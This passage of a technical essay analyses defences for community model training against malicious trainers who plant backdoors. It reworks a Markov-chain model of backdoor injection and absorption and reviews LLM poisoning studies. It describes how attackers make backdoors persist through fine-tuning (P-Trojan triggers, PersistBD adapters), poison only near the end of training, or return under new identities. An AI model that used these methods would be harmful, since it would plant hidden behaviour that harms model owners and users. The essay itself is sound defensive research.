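A simpler way to soften exclusion is to readmit everyone periodically. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) tests a method that excludes suspicious machines but resets every three or six passes through the data. A machine that malfunctioned temporarily can then return, along with its data, and the method's theoretical guarantee still holds. However, each reset also readmits attackers. In the running example, the 50 attackers would take about 556 more malicious steps after each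 reset before the owner had excluded them all again. With a reset every 10,000 steps, they would take about 5.6% of all steps throughout training.

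## From fewer malicious steps to a clean model

The owner lowers the malicious selection probability, p, to get a model with no working backdoor, but p does not directly measure whether a backdoor still works. A backdoor may last for thousands of steps after the malicious trainers' last turn, or fade within a few. Seddik and colleagues connect the two with a mathematical model in which malicious steps strengthen a backdoor and honest steps weaken it. They call this weakening *absorption*. Because of it, the final model may still be clean even though their scheme can let most poisoned updates through unchecked.

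### Why honest training wears a backdoor away

Seddik and colleagues attribute absorption to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose abilities that their current training does not exercise. Honest batches contain no triggers, so training on them does not reinforce the model's response to a trigger. As the parameters change to fit other examples, the link between the trigger and the attacker's output can weaken.

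A formula for the effect of a single honest step comes from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output, and let G_b be its gradient. Let G_c be the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. An honest step of size η moves the parameters by −η·G_c, so

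L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η · (G_b · G_c)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Honest training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, but strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. Zhan and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors in three language models and found a negative value each time. The formula holds only for one small step, because both gradients change as training continues.

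Seddik and colleagues leave gradients out of their model and describe a backdoor by two numbers. The injection budget, τ, is the number of malicious steps needed to make the backdoor work. The absorption lifespan, π, is the number of consecutive honest steps it then survives. A backdoor counts as working while its attack success rate is at least a set threshold (50% in their experiments). With π = 27, it stops working at the 28th consecutive honest step.

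### The chain

The model is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the τ injection states, I(0) to I(τ − 1), the backdoor does not work yet, and the number in brackets counts the malicious steps so far. In the π + 1 absorption states, A(0) to A(π), the backdoor works, and the number counts the honest steps since the last malicious one. Each training step is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p.

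- In an injection state, a malicious step moves the chain forward by one. From I(τ − 1) it leads to A(0), and the backdoor starts to work.
- In an absorption state, an honest step moves the chain forward by one, and a malicious step sends it back to A(0), which undoes all the fading so far.
- An honest step from A(π) stops the backdoor working. The chain then returns to I(τ − 1), where a single further malicious step revives the backdoor.

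Seddik and colleagues consider two extremes for how an honest step affects a half-built backdoor. In the *preserving case*, it has no effect, so the attacker keeps its progress and needs τ malicious steps in total. In the *resetting case*, it erases all progress, so the attacker needs τ malicious steps in a row.

Suppose τ = 2 and π = 1, and the steps run malicious, honest, malicious, honest, honest. In the preserving case, the backdoor starts working at the third step, survives the fourth and stops working at the fifth. In the resetting case, it never works because an honest step separates the two malicious ones.

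### How long injection and absorption take

In the preserving case, each malicious step takes an average of 1/p steps to come round, so the expected time until the backdoor works is

μ_I = τ/p

For the resetting case, let E(k) be the expected time to get k malicious steps in a row. The attacker must first get k − 1 in a row, which takes E(k − 1) steps on average, and then take one more step. If that step is honest, which has probability q, the whole attempt starts again. So E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + q·E(k), which rearranges to E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/p. Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

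μ_I = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^τ = (1 − p^τ)/(q·p^τ)

With p = 0.5 and τ = 10, the attacker needs 20 steps on average in the preserving case and 2,046 in the resetting case.

Absorption is the same problem with the roles exchanged. The honest trainers need π + 1 steps in a row, and any malicious step makes them start again, so the expected time for which the backdoor keeps working is

μ_A = (1 − q^(π+1))/(p·q^(π+1))

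With q = 0.5 and π = 5, this is 126 steps.

Once the backdoor has faded, the attacker is one malicious step short of reviving it. Let μ′ be the expected time to revive it. In the preserving case, μ′ = 1/p. In the resetting case, the next step either revives the backdoor or sends the attacker back to the beginning, so μ′ = 1 + q·μ_I, which simplifies to 1/p^τ.

### The long-run share of time with a working backdoor

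If p stays fixed, the model alternates between an average of μ_A steps with a working backdoor and an average of μ′ steps without one. In the long run, the backdoor is present for a share of the time equal to

μ_A / (μ_A + μ′)

The table recomputes this share for τ = 10 and π = 5, and agrees with the percentages that Seddik and colleagues give.

| Honest steps | Case | μ_A | μ′ | Share of time present |
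|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | preserving | 126 | 2 | 98.4% |
| 50% | resetting | 126 | 1,024 | 11.0% |
| 90% | preserving | 8.8 | 10 | 46.9% |
| 90% | resetting | 8.8 | 10 billion | 0.0% |

However, the μ′ column in the paper's table lists 20 and 2,046 for the rows with 50% honest steps, which are the values of μ_I, the time to build a backdoor from nothing. Putting them into the formula would give 86.3% and 5.8% instead of 98.4% and 11.0%, so the percentages are right and the column appears to contain the wrong quantity.

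The two quantities also reflect different assumptions about what absorption does. Elsewhere in the paper, Seddik and colleagues write that π + 1 honest steps completely nullify the attacker's progress. If so, μ_I would be the right time to use, and with 90% honest steps in the preserving case, the share would fall from 46.9% to 8.1%. Their chain is based on the more cautious assumption that a faded backdoor is easy to revive.

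In the preserving case, the formula for the share simplifies to

1 − q^(π+1)

which is the chance that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was malicious. The injection budget has dropped out. A larger τ delays the first appearance of the backdoor but makes no difference afterwards, because the attacker never has to rebuild it from nothing. Seddik and colleagues conclude that an attacker does best to make τ small relative to π, which is true in the resetting case. With τ = 5 and π = 10, and half the steps honest, the share there rises from 11.0% to 99.2%.

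The choice between the two cases matters far more than the exact values of τ and π. When nine in ten steps are honest, the backdoor is present nearly half the time in one case and almost never in the other.

### Adding audits and weight cuts

Audits enter the chain in two ways. The first is that the owner throws away the poisoned updates it catches, so the chance that a step adds poison to the model falls from p to

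p′ = p·(1 − v·d)

With v = 0.1 and d = 0.9, p′ is 0.91·p. Seddik and colleagues count discarded updates as honest steps. This slightly favors the owner, because a discarded update leaves the model unchanged and so does not weaken the backdoor.

Discarding updates helps little in the preserving case. With τ = 10, π = 5 and half the steps malicious, it lowers the share from 98.4% to 97.4%. In the resetting case, the share falls from 11.0% to 3.0%, because the attacker needs ten malicious steps in a row and each discarded one breaks the run.

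The weight cuts have the larger effect, but they build up slowly. Each penalty lowers p, which changes the chances of moving between states during training, so the long-run formula no longer applies exactly. It remains a good approximation as long as p changes slowly compared with the time a backdoor takes to appear and disappear. In both cases, the share of time with a working backdoor tends to zero as p does. But p falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the protection achieved in practice depends on how low p gets before training ends.

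### The experiment

Seddik and colleagues tested the scheme by training ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each malicious batch, 30% of the pictures carried a 3 × 3 pixel patch meant to make the model classify pictures from class 5 (dogs, in the usual numbering) as class 2 (birds). The settings were the same as in the earlier worked example, with half of the 100 trainers malicious, and the results are averages over ten runs.

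| Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single trainer, no defence | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| Absorption alone, half the trainers malicious | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Absorption with audits and weight cuts | 7.20% | 80.06% |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Some of the remaining 7.20% attack success rate may come from ordinary mistakes rather than the backdoor. Seddik and colleagues also saw a small attack success rate in runs without malicious trainers, which they attributed to randomness in training.

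Absorption alone achieved almost nothing in this test, as the chain predicts when half the trainers are malicious. Seddik and colleagues fitted τ = 2 and π = 27 from runs of 1,000 steps. When half the steps are malicious, it takes about 537 million steps on average to get 28 honest steps in a row. Discarding 9% of the poisoned updates shortens this to roughly 50 million. If the chain is right, nearly all the improvement from 99.52% to 7.20% must therefore come from the weight cuts.

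The experiment covers one attack on a model far smaller than the language models that motivate the paper. Seddik and colleagues simulated a detector with no false alarms instead of running Proof-of-Training-Steps on the image classifier. Their results table does not show the spread across the ten runs.

### Whether the weight cuts can explain the result

Under the paper's rule, a detection cuts only the caught trainer's weight. The earlier calculation for this rule gave a p of about 0.22 after 10,000 steps, the longest run in the experiments. The owner discards 9% of the poisoned updates, so p′ is about 0.20.

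With π = 27, this is much too high for absorption to work. In the preserving case, the backdoor is absent only if the last 28 steps were all honest. The probability of that is 0.8^28, or about 0.2%, so the backdoor would be present 99.8% of the time. In the resetting case, it would be present about 99% of the time, because two malicious steps in a row are still common. A working backdoor by definition succeeds on at least half of triggered inputs, so the average attack success rate at the end of the run should be at least 49%, but Seddik and colleagues report 7.20%.

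The result fits much better if each detection cuts the weight of all 50 malicious trainers at once, as it would in a simulation that kept a single weight for the whole group. The predictions below are for step 10,000, with τ = 2 and π = 27.

| Who loses weight after a detection | p | Backdoor present, preserving case | Backdoor present, resetting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trainer caught | about 0.22 | 99.8% | about 99% |
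| All malicious trainers | about 0.005 | 11% to 13% | under 0.1% |

An average attack success rate of 7.20% means the backdoor was present at most 14.4% of the time. Cutting the weight of the whole malicious group satisfies this limit in both cases, but a real owner could not do this, because catching one malicious trainer does not reveal the others.

It is also unclear from the table whether the 7.20% comes from a run of 1,000 or 10,000 steps. If it was 1,000, the gap is wider, because p would still be about 0.46 under the written rule.

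A different pair of lifespans could also close the gap in the resetting case, but not in the preserving case. With τ = 4 and π = 9, the chain predicts that in the resetting case a backdoor is present 99.2% of the time without audits and about 6% of the time after 10,000 steps with audits and individual penalties. Both figures are compatible with the experiment, although these lifespans are not the fitted values. In the preserving case, no value of π would work. Even if one honest step disabled the backdoor, it would be present 20% of the time at p′ = 0.20, above the 14.4% limit.

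The 1,000-step runs do not show which explanation is correct. With half the trainers malicious and the audits switched on, Seddik and colleagues found that attack success stayed close to its maximum and followed the preserving case, as it would under individual penalties. If each detection instead cut the whole group's weight, the backdoor would still be present in the preserving case 70% to 78% of the time at step 1,000, and more than 90% on average over the run. The description does not specify whether the reported mean covers the whole run or only its end.

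The 10,000-step run with absorption alone also suggests that the fitted lifespan does not fully describe how the backdoor fades. Attack success repeatedly dipped and recovered during that run. If any of those dips went below the 50% threshold, the backdoor was fading much sooner than π = 27 allows, because there was almost no chance of 28 honest steps in a row in a run of that length.

The paper links to no code that would show how the simulation handled weights, so the discrepancy is unresolved. The 7.20% figure may still be correct, but it should not count as evidence for individual penalties of 20% until someone reproduces it with a separate weight for each trainer.

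If the owner penalises trainers individually, and τ = 2 and π = 27 are right, the model needs far longer training before it is reliably clean. In the resetting case, the share of time with a working backdoor drops below 1% once p falls to about 1.8%, which takes roughly 125,000 to 157,000 steps. In the preserving case, p has to fall to about 0.04%, which takes 5.6 to 7.1 million steps.

### Which case is closer to real training

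Experiments on language models favour the case in which honest steps preserve a half-built backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, and 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Long stretches of clean training separated the poisoned documents, so the attack could not have worked if honest steps erased a half-built backdoor.

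A more controlled test by Souly and colleagues had a similar result. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, using poisoned batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given number of poisoned examples per batch, the attack took about the same total number of poisoned examples at each spacing, so even four clean steps between poisoned ones did not undo the attacker's progress.

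The same experiments support the idea of an injection budget. When every example in a batch was poisoned, about four batches were enough, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through training. Spreading the same number of poisoned examples over more batches made them more effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

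These attackers only supplied training examples and did not compute updates, but that difference does not matter much here because the malicious trainers in Seddik and colleagues' model also attack by swapping in a poisoned batch.

### How long backdoors last in language models

The evidence on π is less encouraging for the owner. Souly and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on five poisoned batches near the end of its training, then for about 1,000 clean steps. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in clean steps.

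Seddik and colleagues instead describe absorption as a proportional loss at each honest step. At that rate, a backdoor that falls from 100% to 50% in 28 steps would fall to about 8% after 100 steps and 0.1% after 280. A logarithmic decline starts fast and then slows, so a weakened backdoor can remain for a very long time.

One number may not be enough to describe a backdoor's persistence. In further runs of at least 1,700 clean steps, Souly and colleagues compared three backdoors that had all begun with almost perfect success but had been planted with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. The backdoors faded at different rates, and one that dropped faster at first had a higher success rate than another after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. The owner of a community-trained model would have even less information,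 since they would not know how the attacker had planted the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues tested how well backdoors survive longer clean training. They taught three coding models to upload a file of passwords when a particular comment appeared in the code, and the attack initially worked 100% of the time. They then gave each model 3,000 clean updates of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of successful work. Attack success fell to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model.

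Honest training had brought the success rates of all three backdoors below the 50% threshold. In Seddik and colleagues' chain, a backdoor with a 20% success rate counts as absent, but an attacker who can steal passwords one time in five still has a useful attack. Even a correct prediction that the backdoor is absent 99% of the time would therefore leave room for some harm.

Another 3,100 updates on the same data reduced the success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then continued training from a copy saved near the end of that run, using the old data in one branch and new examples in the other. Success was still 16% after 800 updates on the old data, but it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on the new examples. The new examples were failed attempts at coding tasks, and that branch ran for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new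 data. It does suggest that the number of honest steps is not the only factor, since absorption may slow down once the model has learned what it can from a dataset.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, barely changed attack success, which was 7%, 20% and 8% in the three models after 150 steps. When the trigger appeared at the first possible place in the conversation, success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. The overall effect may have been small because an agent that never encounters the trigger during this training is not penalized for obeying it. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause of the increase open.

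### Backdoors built to last

All these figures are for attackers who made no special effort to resist absorption. According to the formula for a single honest step, they could resist it by finding a backdoor whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of ordinary training.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes P-Trojan, a method for making a backdoor survive later clean fine-tuning. It tries many combinations of words as the trigger and keeps the one whose gradient is most similar to that of the clean task, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the task was judging film reviews, an ordinary trigger scored 0.20, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. The optimised trigger scored 0.60, and the success rate stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks,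 standard attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while P-Trojan kept more than 99%.

A malicious trainer in a community could probably use this method. It requires a copy of the model and clean data from the task, which Seddik and colleagues assume every trainer has. But the method's benefit may vary a great deal. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their coding agents, 52% of attacks still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger in the same test.

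Zhan and colleagues' own method, PersistBD, keeps the trigger and adjusts the model instead. It trains a small adapter that strengthens the backdoor and makes its gradient more compatible with clean training, then merges the adapter into the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 74% of attacks still worked after the 3,000 clean updates, up from 20%, and 76% still worked after reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods kept the success rate at 100% after fine-tuning, but Zhan and colleagues tested the combination only on an earlier split of the data, in which the attacker's examples overlapped with the developer's.

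PersistBD would be harder to use in community training. Its attacker controls the whole model before anyone else trains it and spends 250 to 500 extra updates preparing it. In community training, a malicious trainer gets only isolated turns between honest steps, and in Seddik and colleagues' setup it can only replace the batch. A trainer that could return any parameters it liked might do the preparation offline and submit the result as a single update. If the owner happened to audit that update by repeating the step, they would probably detect such a large change.

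If backdoors lasted longer, the preserving case would need much more training. For a small p, the share of time with a working backdoor is about (π + 1)·p′, so the steps needed to bring it below 1% grow in proportion to π + 1. Judged by the 50% threshold, the PersistBD backdoor was still working after 3,000 honest updates. With π = 3,000 and the other settings unchanged, the owner would need roughly 600 to 750 million steps, about a hundred times as many as with π = 27.

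### Model size and the stage of training

Model size may also affect persistence. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned. The poisoned data trained them to download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a certain company's name. Each model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, human-preference training and reinforcement learning.

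Hu and colleagues gave the finished models 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. With a file path as the trigger, the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figures were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. Success in a single attempt is less likely, so these figures are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues. The 92.7% figure implies an average success rate of at least about 8% per attempt, and possibly much more.

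Other results do not show the same pattern. Zhan and colleagues' largest model kept less of its backdoor than their 7-billion-parameter model, and Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. The type of trigger and the way the attacker plants it seem to matter at least as much as model size.

Counts of honest steps from one kind of training are also hard to apply to another. A step in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs used 1,024 sequences of text, while one in Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning used eight, and the step sizes differed. The value π = 27 describes one patch in one small image classifier at one set of training settings. An owner who wanted to rely on absorption would have to measure π on its own model, using the most durable backdoor it could build.

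## Attackers who wait, act rarely or return under new names

Most of the calculations so far assume that attackers poison every update from the first step and never change identity. An attacker could also poison only occasionally, behave well until late in training, or abandon an identity that has lost trust and register a new one. Trust weights protect fairly well against occasional poisoning, but much less well against attackers who wait or change names.

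### Poisoning only some of the time

Volunteer computing had this problem long before collaborative training. In projects such as SETI@home, strangers run calculations on their own computers, and a few may deliberately return false results. *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* (Sarmenta, 2001) analyses a defence called spot-checking, in which the organiser checks results at random with probability v. If it catches a worker cheating, it discards all of that worker's results and, where possible, blacklists the worker. With v = 0.1, the computation takes about 11% longer, whereas having several workers do every task and vote on the result at least doubles the work.

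Suppose that a share φ of the workers are saboteurs, that each returns a wrong result with probability r, and that a check always recognises one. A saboteur then survives m tasks with probability (1 − v·r)^m. Only survivors' results count, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is at most

(φ/(1 − φ)) · r · (1 − v·r)^m

A saboteur that cheats more often does more damage if it survives but is less likely to survive. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the most damaging rate, r = 1/(v·(m + 1)). At that rate, the expression is just below

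(φ/(1 − φ)) / (2.718·v·m)

which is the bound that Sarmenta states. For φ = 0.2, v = 0.1 and m = 50, it is about 1.8%. The worst saboteur cheats on about one task in five. Saboteurs that always cheated would cause an error rate of only 0.13%, because the organiser would catch nearly all of them, and saboteurs that cheated on one task in 50 would cause 0.37%. The bound falls in proportion to m, so the longer workers stay, the less a saboteur can achieve at any rate of cheating.

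Sarmenta also proposed a more flexible method, which estimates the probability that each result is correct. The estimate rises with the number of spot-checks the worker has passed and the number of other workers who agree. The organiser repeats a task until the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. In simulations with 200 workers, up to a fifth of them saboteurs, the average error rate stayed within the chosen limit whatever the value of r. But every simulated saboteur cheated at a constant rate, so the simulations did not cover one that passes many checks first and cheats later, when its results count as more credible.

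### Occasional poisoning under weight cuts

Spot-checking is so effective in volunteer computing because a cheat's earlier work can be discarded. This is hard to do in community training because each step starts from the result of the one before, whereas volunteer tasks are independent. With 100 equally weighted trainers, a trainer's first turn comes after about 100 steps on average. To undo everything a caught trainer had done, the owner would have to restore the model from before that turn and repeat almost the whole run.

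Poisoned updates that escape a check therefore stay in the model, so the number each attacker gets in before the owner acts is important. Under outright exclusion, this number hardly depends on r. If each poisoned update has a 9% chance of being caught, an attacker who poisons less often still submits about 11 of them on average, given enough time, but over a longer period.

Partial weight cuts have a similar property. An attacker that poisons a fraction r of its turns receives a penalty on a fraction r·v·d of them, so late in training the malicious selection probability is about f/(r·v·d·S·t). Only a fraction r of the malicious turns are poisoned, so the share of all steps that are poisoned is

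r · f/(r·v·d·S·t) = f/(v·d·S·t)

and r cancels out. The table uses the smooth approximation for n = 100, f = 50, v = 0.1, d = 0.9 and S = 0.2, with no false alarms.

| Steps | Poisoned share, r = 1 | Poisoned share, r = 0.2 | p, r = 1 | p, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23% | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 0.29% | 0.28% | 1.4% |

Attackers that poison one turn in five thus get fewer poisoned updates into the model early on and about the same number per step later. But they keep more weight, which they could use for a concentrated attack near the end.

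Fewer poisoned updates may also be enough, so an attacker with a durable backdoor has little reason to poison every turn. With the lifespans Seddik and colleagues fitted (τ = 2 and π = 27), poisoning 8% of steps would keep a backdoor working about 89% of the time in the preserving case and 38% in the resetting case.

The cancellation also requires permanent penalties. Under the earlier recovery rule, which raises a trainer's weight by 10% after each passed audit, an attacker that poisons one turn in five would stay close to full weight. If half the trainers did this, roughly 9% of all steps would be poisoned, however long training lasted.

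### Coming back under a new name

Blacklisting works only if the organiser can recognise a worker that returns. Otherwise, a saboteur can do l tasks, leave before its chance of being caught grows too large, and rejoin under a new name. Sarmenta gives the resulting error bound as roughly φ/(v·l). The saboteur chooses l, so the bound no longer falls as the project goes on. With φ = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the bound is 4% if the saboteur leaves after 50 tasks and 20% if it leaves after ten, which is no better than accepting every result unchecked.

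Seddik and colleagues assume a fixed group of trainers and give no rule for newcomers. If newcomers started with a trust weight of 1, an attacker could restore its full weight after every penalty by re-registering. With half the trainers malicious, p would stay near 50% for the whole run. A harsher penalty would not help, because even an excluded attacker could register under a new name.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines how well a system can tell participants apart when it knows them only through messages. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, the only direct evidence that two identities belong to different participants is that together they can do something one participant could not. For example, a system could require every identity to complete a timed puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none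 to check.

Douceur proves that an attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest participant the system is meant to admit can pass such a test as 1,000 identities. He also proves that the system must test all identities at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can reuse its computer to pass as one identity after another, without limit. A training project that admits people as they arrive cannot meet this condition, so an entry puzzle requires computation for each new name but does not cap the number of names.

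When participants can easily take new names, honest newcomers suffer too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a repeated game in which players meet at random, build reputations, and can change identity whenever they like. Much cooperation is still possible if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players until they have earned a reputation. If the group treated newcomers better than known offenders, offenders would return under new names.

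Dues are unwelcoming to newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium of their game can sustain significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. The proof assumes many players with finite lives and a small chance of mistakes. A training project differs from this game because its owner can check work and set the rules of entry. But a penalised trainer still has an incentive to return under a new name if new trainers get more weight.

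### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

A system can discourage attackers from returning under new names by giving newcomers a low starting weight. Suppose the original trainers start at 1 and later arrivals at 0.1. With S = 0.2, an original attacker needs 11 penalties before its weight drops below 0.1 and a new name becomes worthwhile. If all 50 attackers then re-registered after every further penalty, p would settle at about 9% instead of staying at 50%.

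Honest newcomers would need a way to increase their weight. If each passed audit raises weight by 10%, a newcomer has to pass 25 audits to get from 0.1 to 1. With a total weight of 100 and a tenth of steps audited, this takes about 100,000 steps, ten times as long as Seddik and colleagues' longest experiment. Halving the starting weight roughly halves the share that returning attackers can hold, but it doubles the newcomer's wait. The owner can shorten the wait by auditing newcomers more often, to about 10,000 steps if it audits every step they do.

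A deposit requires money from newcomers instead of time. Suppose a trainer pays a deposit D and forfeits it when it fails an audit. An attacker then loses 0.09·D on average for each poisoned update, whatever name it uses. An honest trainer with a 1% false-alarm rate loses 0.001·D per turn on average, or a tenth of a deposit over 100 turns. Even so, a backdoor that needs only two poisoned steps would cost an attacker just 0.18·D on average. For that cost alone to deter the attacker, the deposit would have to be more than five times what the backdoor is worth to them. Many honest volunteers could not afford that, and a well-funded attacker might pay anyway.

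Verifying identities can prevent attackers from returning under new names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority must ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. According to the survey, this can be expensive and can become a bottleneck in a large system.

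| Remedy | What a returning attacker keeps | What an honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight of 1 | Full influence | Nothing |
| Starting weight of 0.1 | About 9% of steps, with 50 attackers | About 100,000 steps at reduced weight |
| Deposit D | Full influence, at 0.09·D per poisoned update | Money tied up, plus 0.001·D per turn if u = 1% |
| Verified identity | Nothing, if verification works | Privacy, and the time the check takes |

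Community training already has a central owner who could check identities. This seems practical, and is probably the best choice, for a few dozen trainers with expensive hardware. If there are thousands of anonymous volunteers, giving newcomers a low starting weight and auditing them often at first would keep the project open, but it wouldn't stop someone from registering ten names at once.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) starts newcomers at 0 on a reputation scale from 0 to 1, so an offender cannot gain reputation by whitewashing, which means shedding a bad record under a new identity. Newcomers can still take part. In the paper's experiments, the server ignored an update that arrived from a peer with zero reputation half of the time.

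Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 peers for 500 rounds, with ten malicious peers that sent bad updates 80% of the time. One of the ten began to behave well at round 100, and its reputation reached the honest peers' average only around round 360. They argue that this slow climb discourages whitewashing and Sybil attacks. The evidence is indirect, because no peer in the simulation left and returned. An honest peer that joins late also faces the same slow climb.

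### Behaving well until the attack

A trust weight records past behaviour, so a malicious trainer that does every step honestly keeps its full weight if there are no false alarms. Its chance of selection rises as other attackers lose weight. Yu and colleagues (2008) note in *SybilGuard* that, in reputation systems generally, false identities can behave well at first and attack later, and the damage can far exceed their earlier contribution. For example, destroying someone's backup data does more harm than the benefit of having stored it.

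Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also simulated an honest peer that turned malicious at round 100. Its reputation took until about round 260 to settle at the level of the other malicious peers. With 80% of its updates bad, it would have produced about 128 bad updates by then. The researchers describe this as a fast drop and a suitable response, which may be true for a server that also examines the updates, as theirs does. An owner that checks only a tenth of the work would be more exposed to such an attacker.

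Seddik and colleagues handle late attacks by assuming a *blind horizon*, meaning that attackers do not know when training will end. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the end date could limit its poisoning to the final steps. The backdoor would then not fade, because no honest steps would follow.

The weight cuts would fail too. Suppose the 50 malicious trainers behave honestly until 20 steps before the end and then poison every turn they get. Earlier audits would find nothing, because these trainers would not yet have poisoned any updates. In the last 20 steps they would get about ten turns, and the owner would catch fewer than one of their updates on average. With τ = 2 and π = 27, the finished model would have a more than 99% chance of containing a working backdoor in the preserving case and about a 96% chance in the resetting case.

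If the end date of training is secret, attackers have to keep the backdoor working for as long as training might continue, which exposes them to more audits. The penalties work slowly, which limits this protection. As calculated above, attackers that poison one turn in five throughout a 10,000-step run could have a working backdoor 89% of the time in the preserving case without knowing the end date.

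The number of training steps may also be hard to keep secret. Seddik and colleagues give every trainer the full training recipe but assume that it does not reveal this number. Many recipes reduce the step size η on a fixed schedule, so a trainer who knows the schedule and the current η can estimate how much training remains. Trainers could also guess the number of steps from the project's budget or announced release date.

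An owner can rely less on secrecy by doing the last steps itself. If π = 27 is right, 28 honest steps, or 0.28% of a 10,000-step run, are enough to push the backdoor below the 50% threshold, whatever the attackers knew. But one backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents survived 3,000 honest steps. To remove a backdoor that persistent, the owner would have to do more than 30% of such a run itself and would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

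### Trust rules for intermittent attackers

*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) presents a detection rule for attackers that choose when to attack. In its setting, agents such as robots try to agree on a number by repeatedly averaging their values with those of their neighbours. With each message, an agent gets a noisy trust score between 0 and 1, based on physical evidence such as the direction of the wireless signal. The score tends to be lower when the sender is attacking.

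Earlier methods added up each neighbour's scores and compared them with a fixed standard, such as an average of 0.5. This can fail against an attacker that is honest most of the time. If honest messages score 0.8 on average and attacks score 0.3, a neighbour that attacks 5% of the time averages 0.775 and would pass indefinitely.

Akgün and colleagues instead have each agent pick its most trusted neighbour and compare the other neighbours' total scores with that neighbour's. The agent distrusts any neighbour whose total falls behind by more than a threshold that changes over time. In the example, the attacker's total falls behind an honest neighbour's by an average of 0.025 per message. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about 2.8 after 100 messages, which is larger than the expected gap of 2.5. After 10,000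 messages, the expected gap is 250 and the standard deviation is about 28. A threshold that grows faster than the noise but slower than the gap will therefore eventually separate the attacker from the honest neighbour.

Akgün and colleagues prove that the probability of misjudging a neighbour falls almost exponentially with time, and that the mistakes stop after some finite but random time. How long this takes depends partly on a lower bound on how often attackers attack. The result is of little use against an attacker that waits and attacks once, because there is no evidence against it until it does the damage. The result also requires all honest agents to have the same average score, which may not be true of trainers with unusual data or hardware.

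Community training would supply the evidence much more slowly. In the consensus problem, every message comes with a trust score, but a training step produces evidence only if the owner audits it. With 100 equally weighted trainers and v = 0.1, each trainer faces about ten audits in 10,000 steps. A trainer that poisons 5% of its turns would fail fewer than one of those audits on average. If honest trainers sometimes failed too, ten audits could not reliably distinguish them from the attacker.

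*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) deals with built-up trust more directly. In its setup, auditors jointly test whether a language model treats two groups of people equally. In each round, an auditor asks the model a fixed number of questions and reports how many concerned each group and how many got a positive decision. A malicious auditor can invent these counts to make an unfair model look fair.

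The other auditors compare each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones. The suspicion score, s, is the largest deviation in standard deviations, up to a maximum of 8, and the report gets a weight of

1/(1 + s)²

A report that exactly matches the sender's history counts in full, one that deviates by one standard deviation counts a quarter as much, and one at the maximum deviation counts 1/81 as much. Each report gets its own score, so trust earned from earlier reports does not carry over to later ones. A report's weight is also locked, so later good behaviour cannot raise it.

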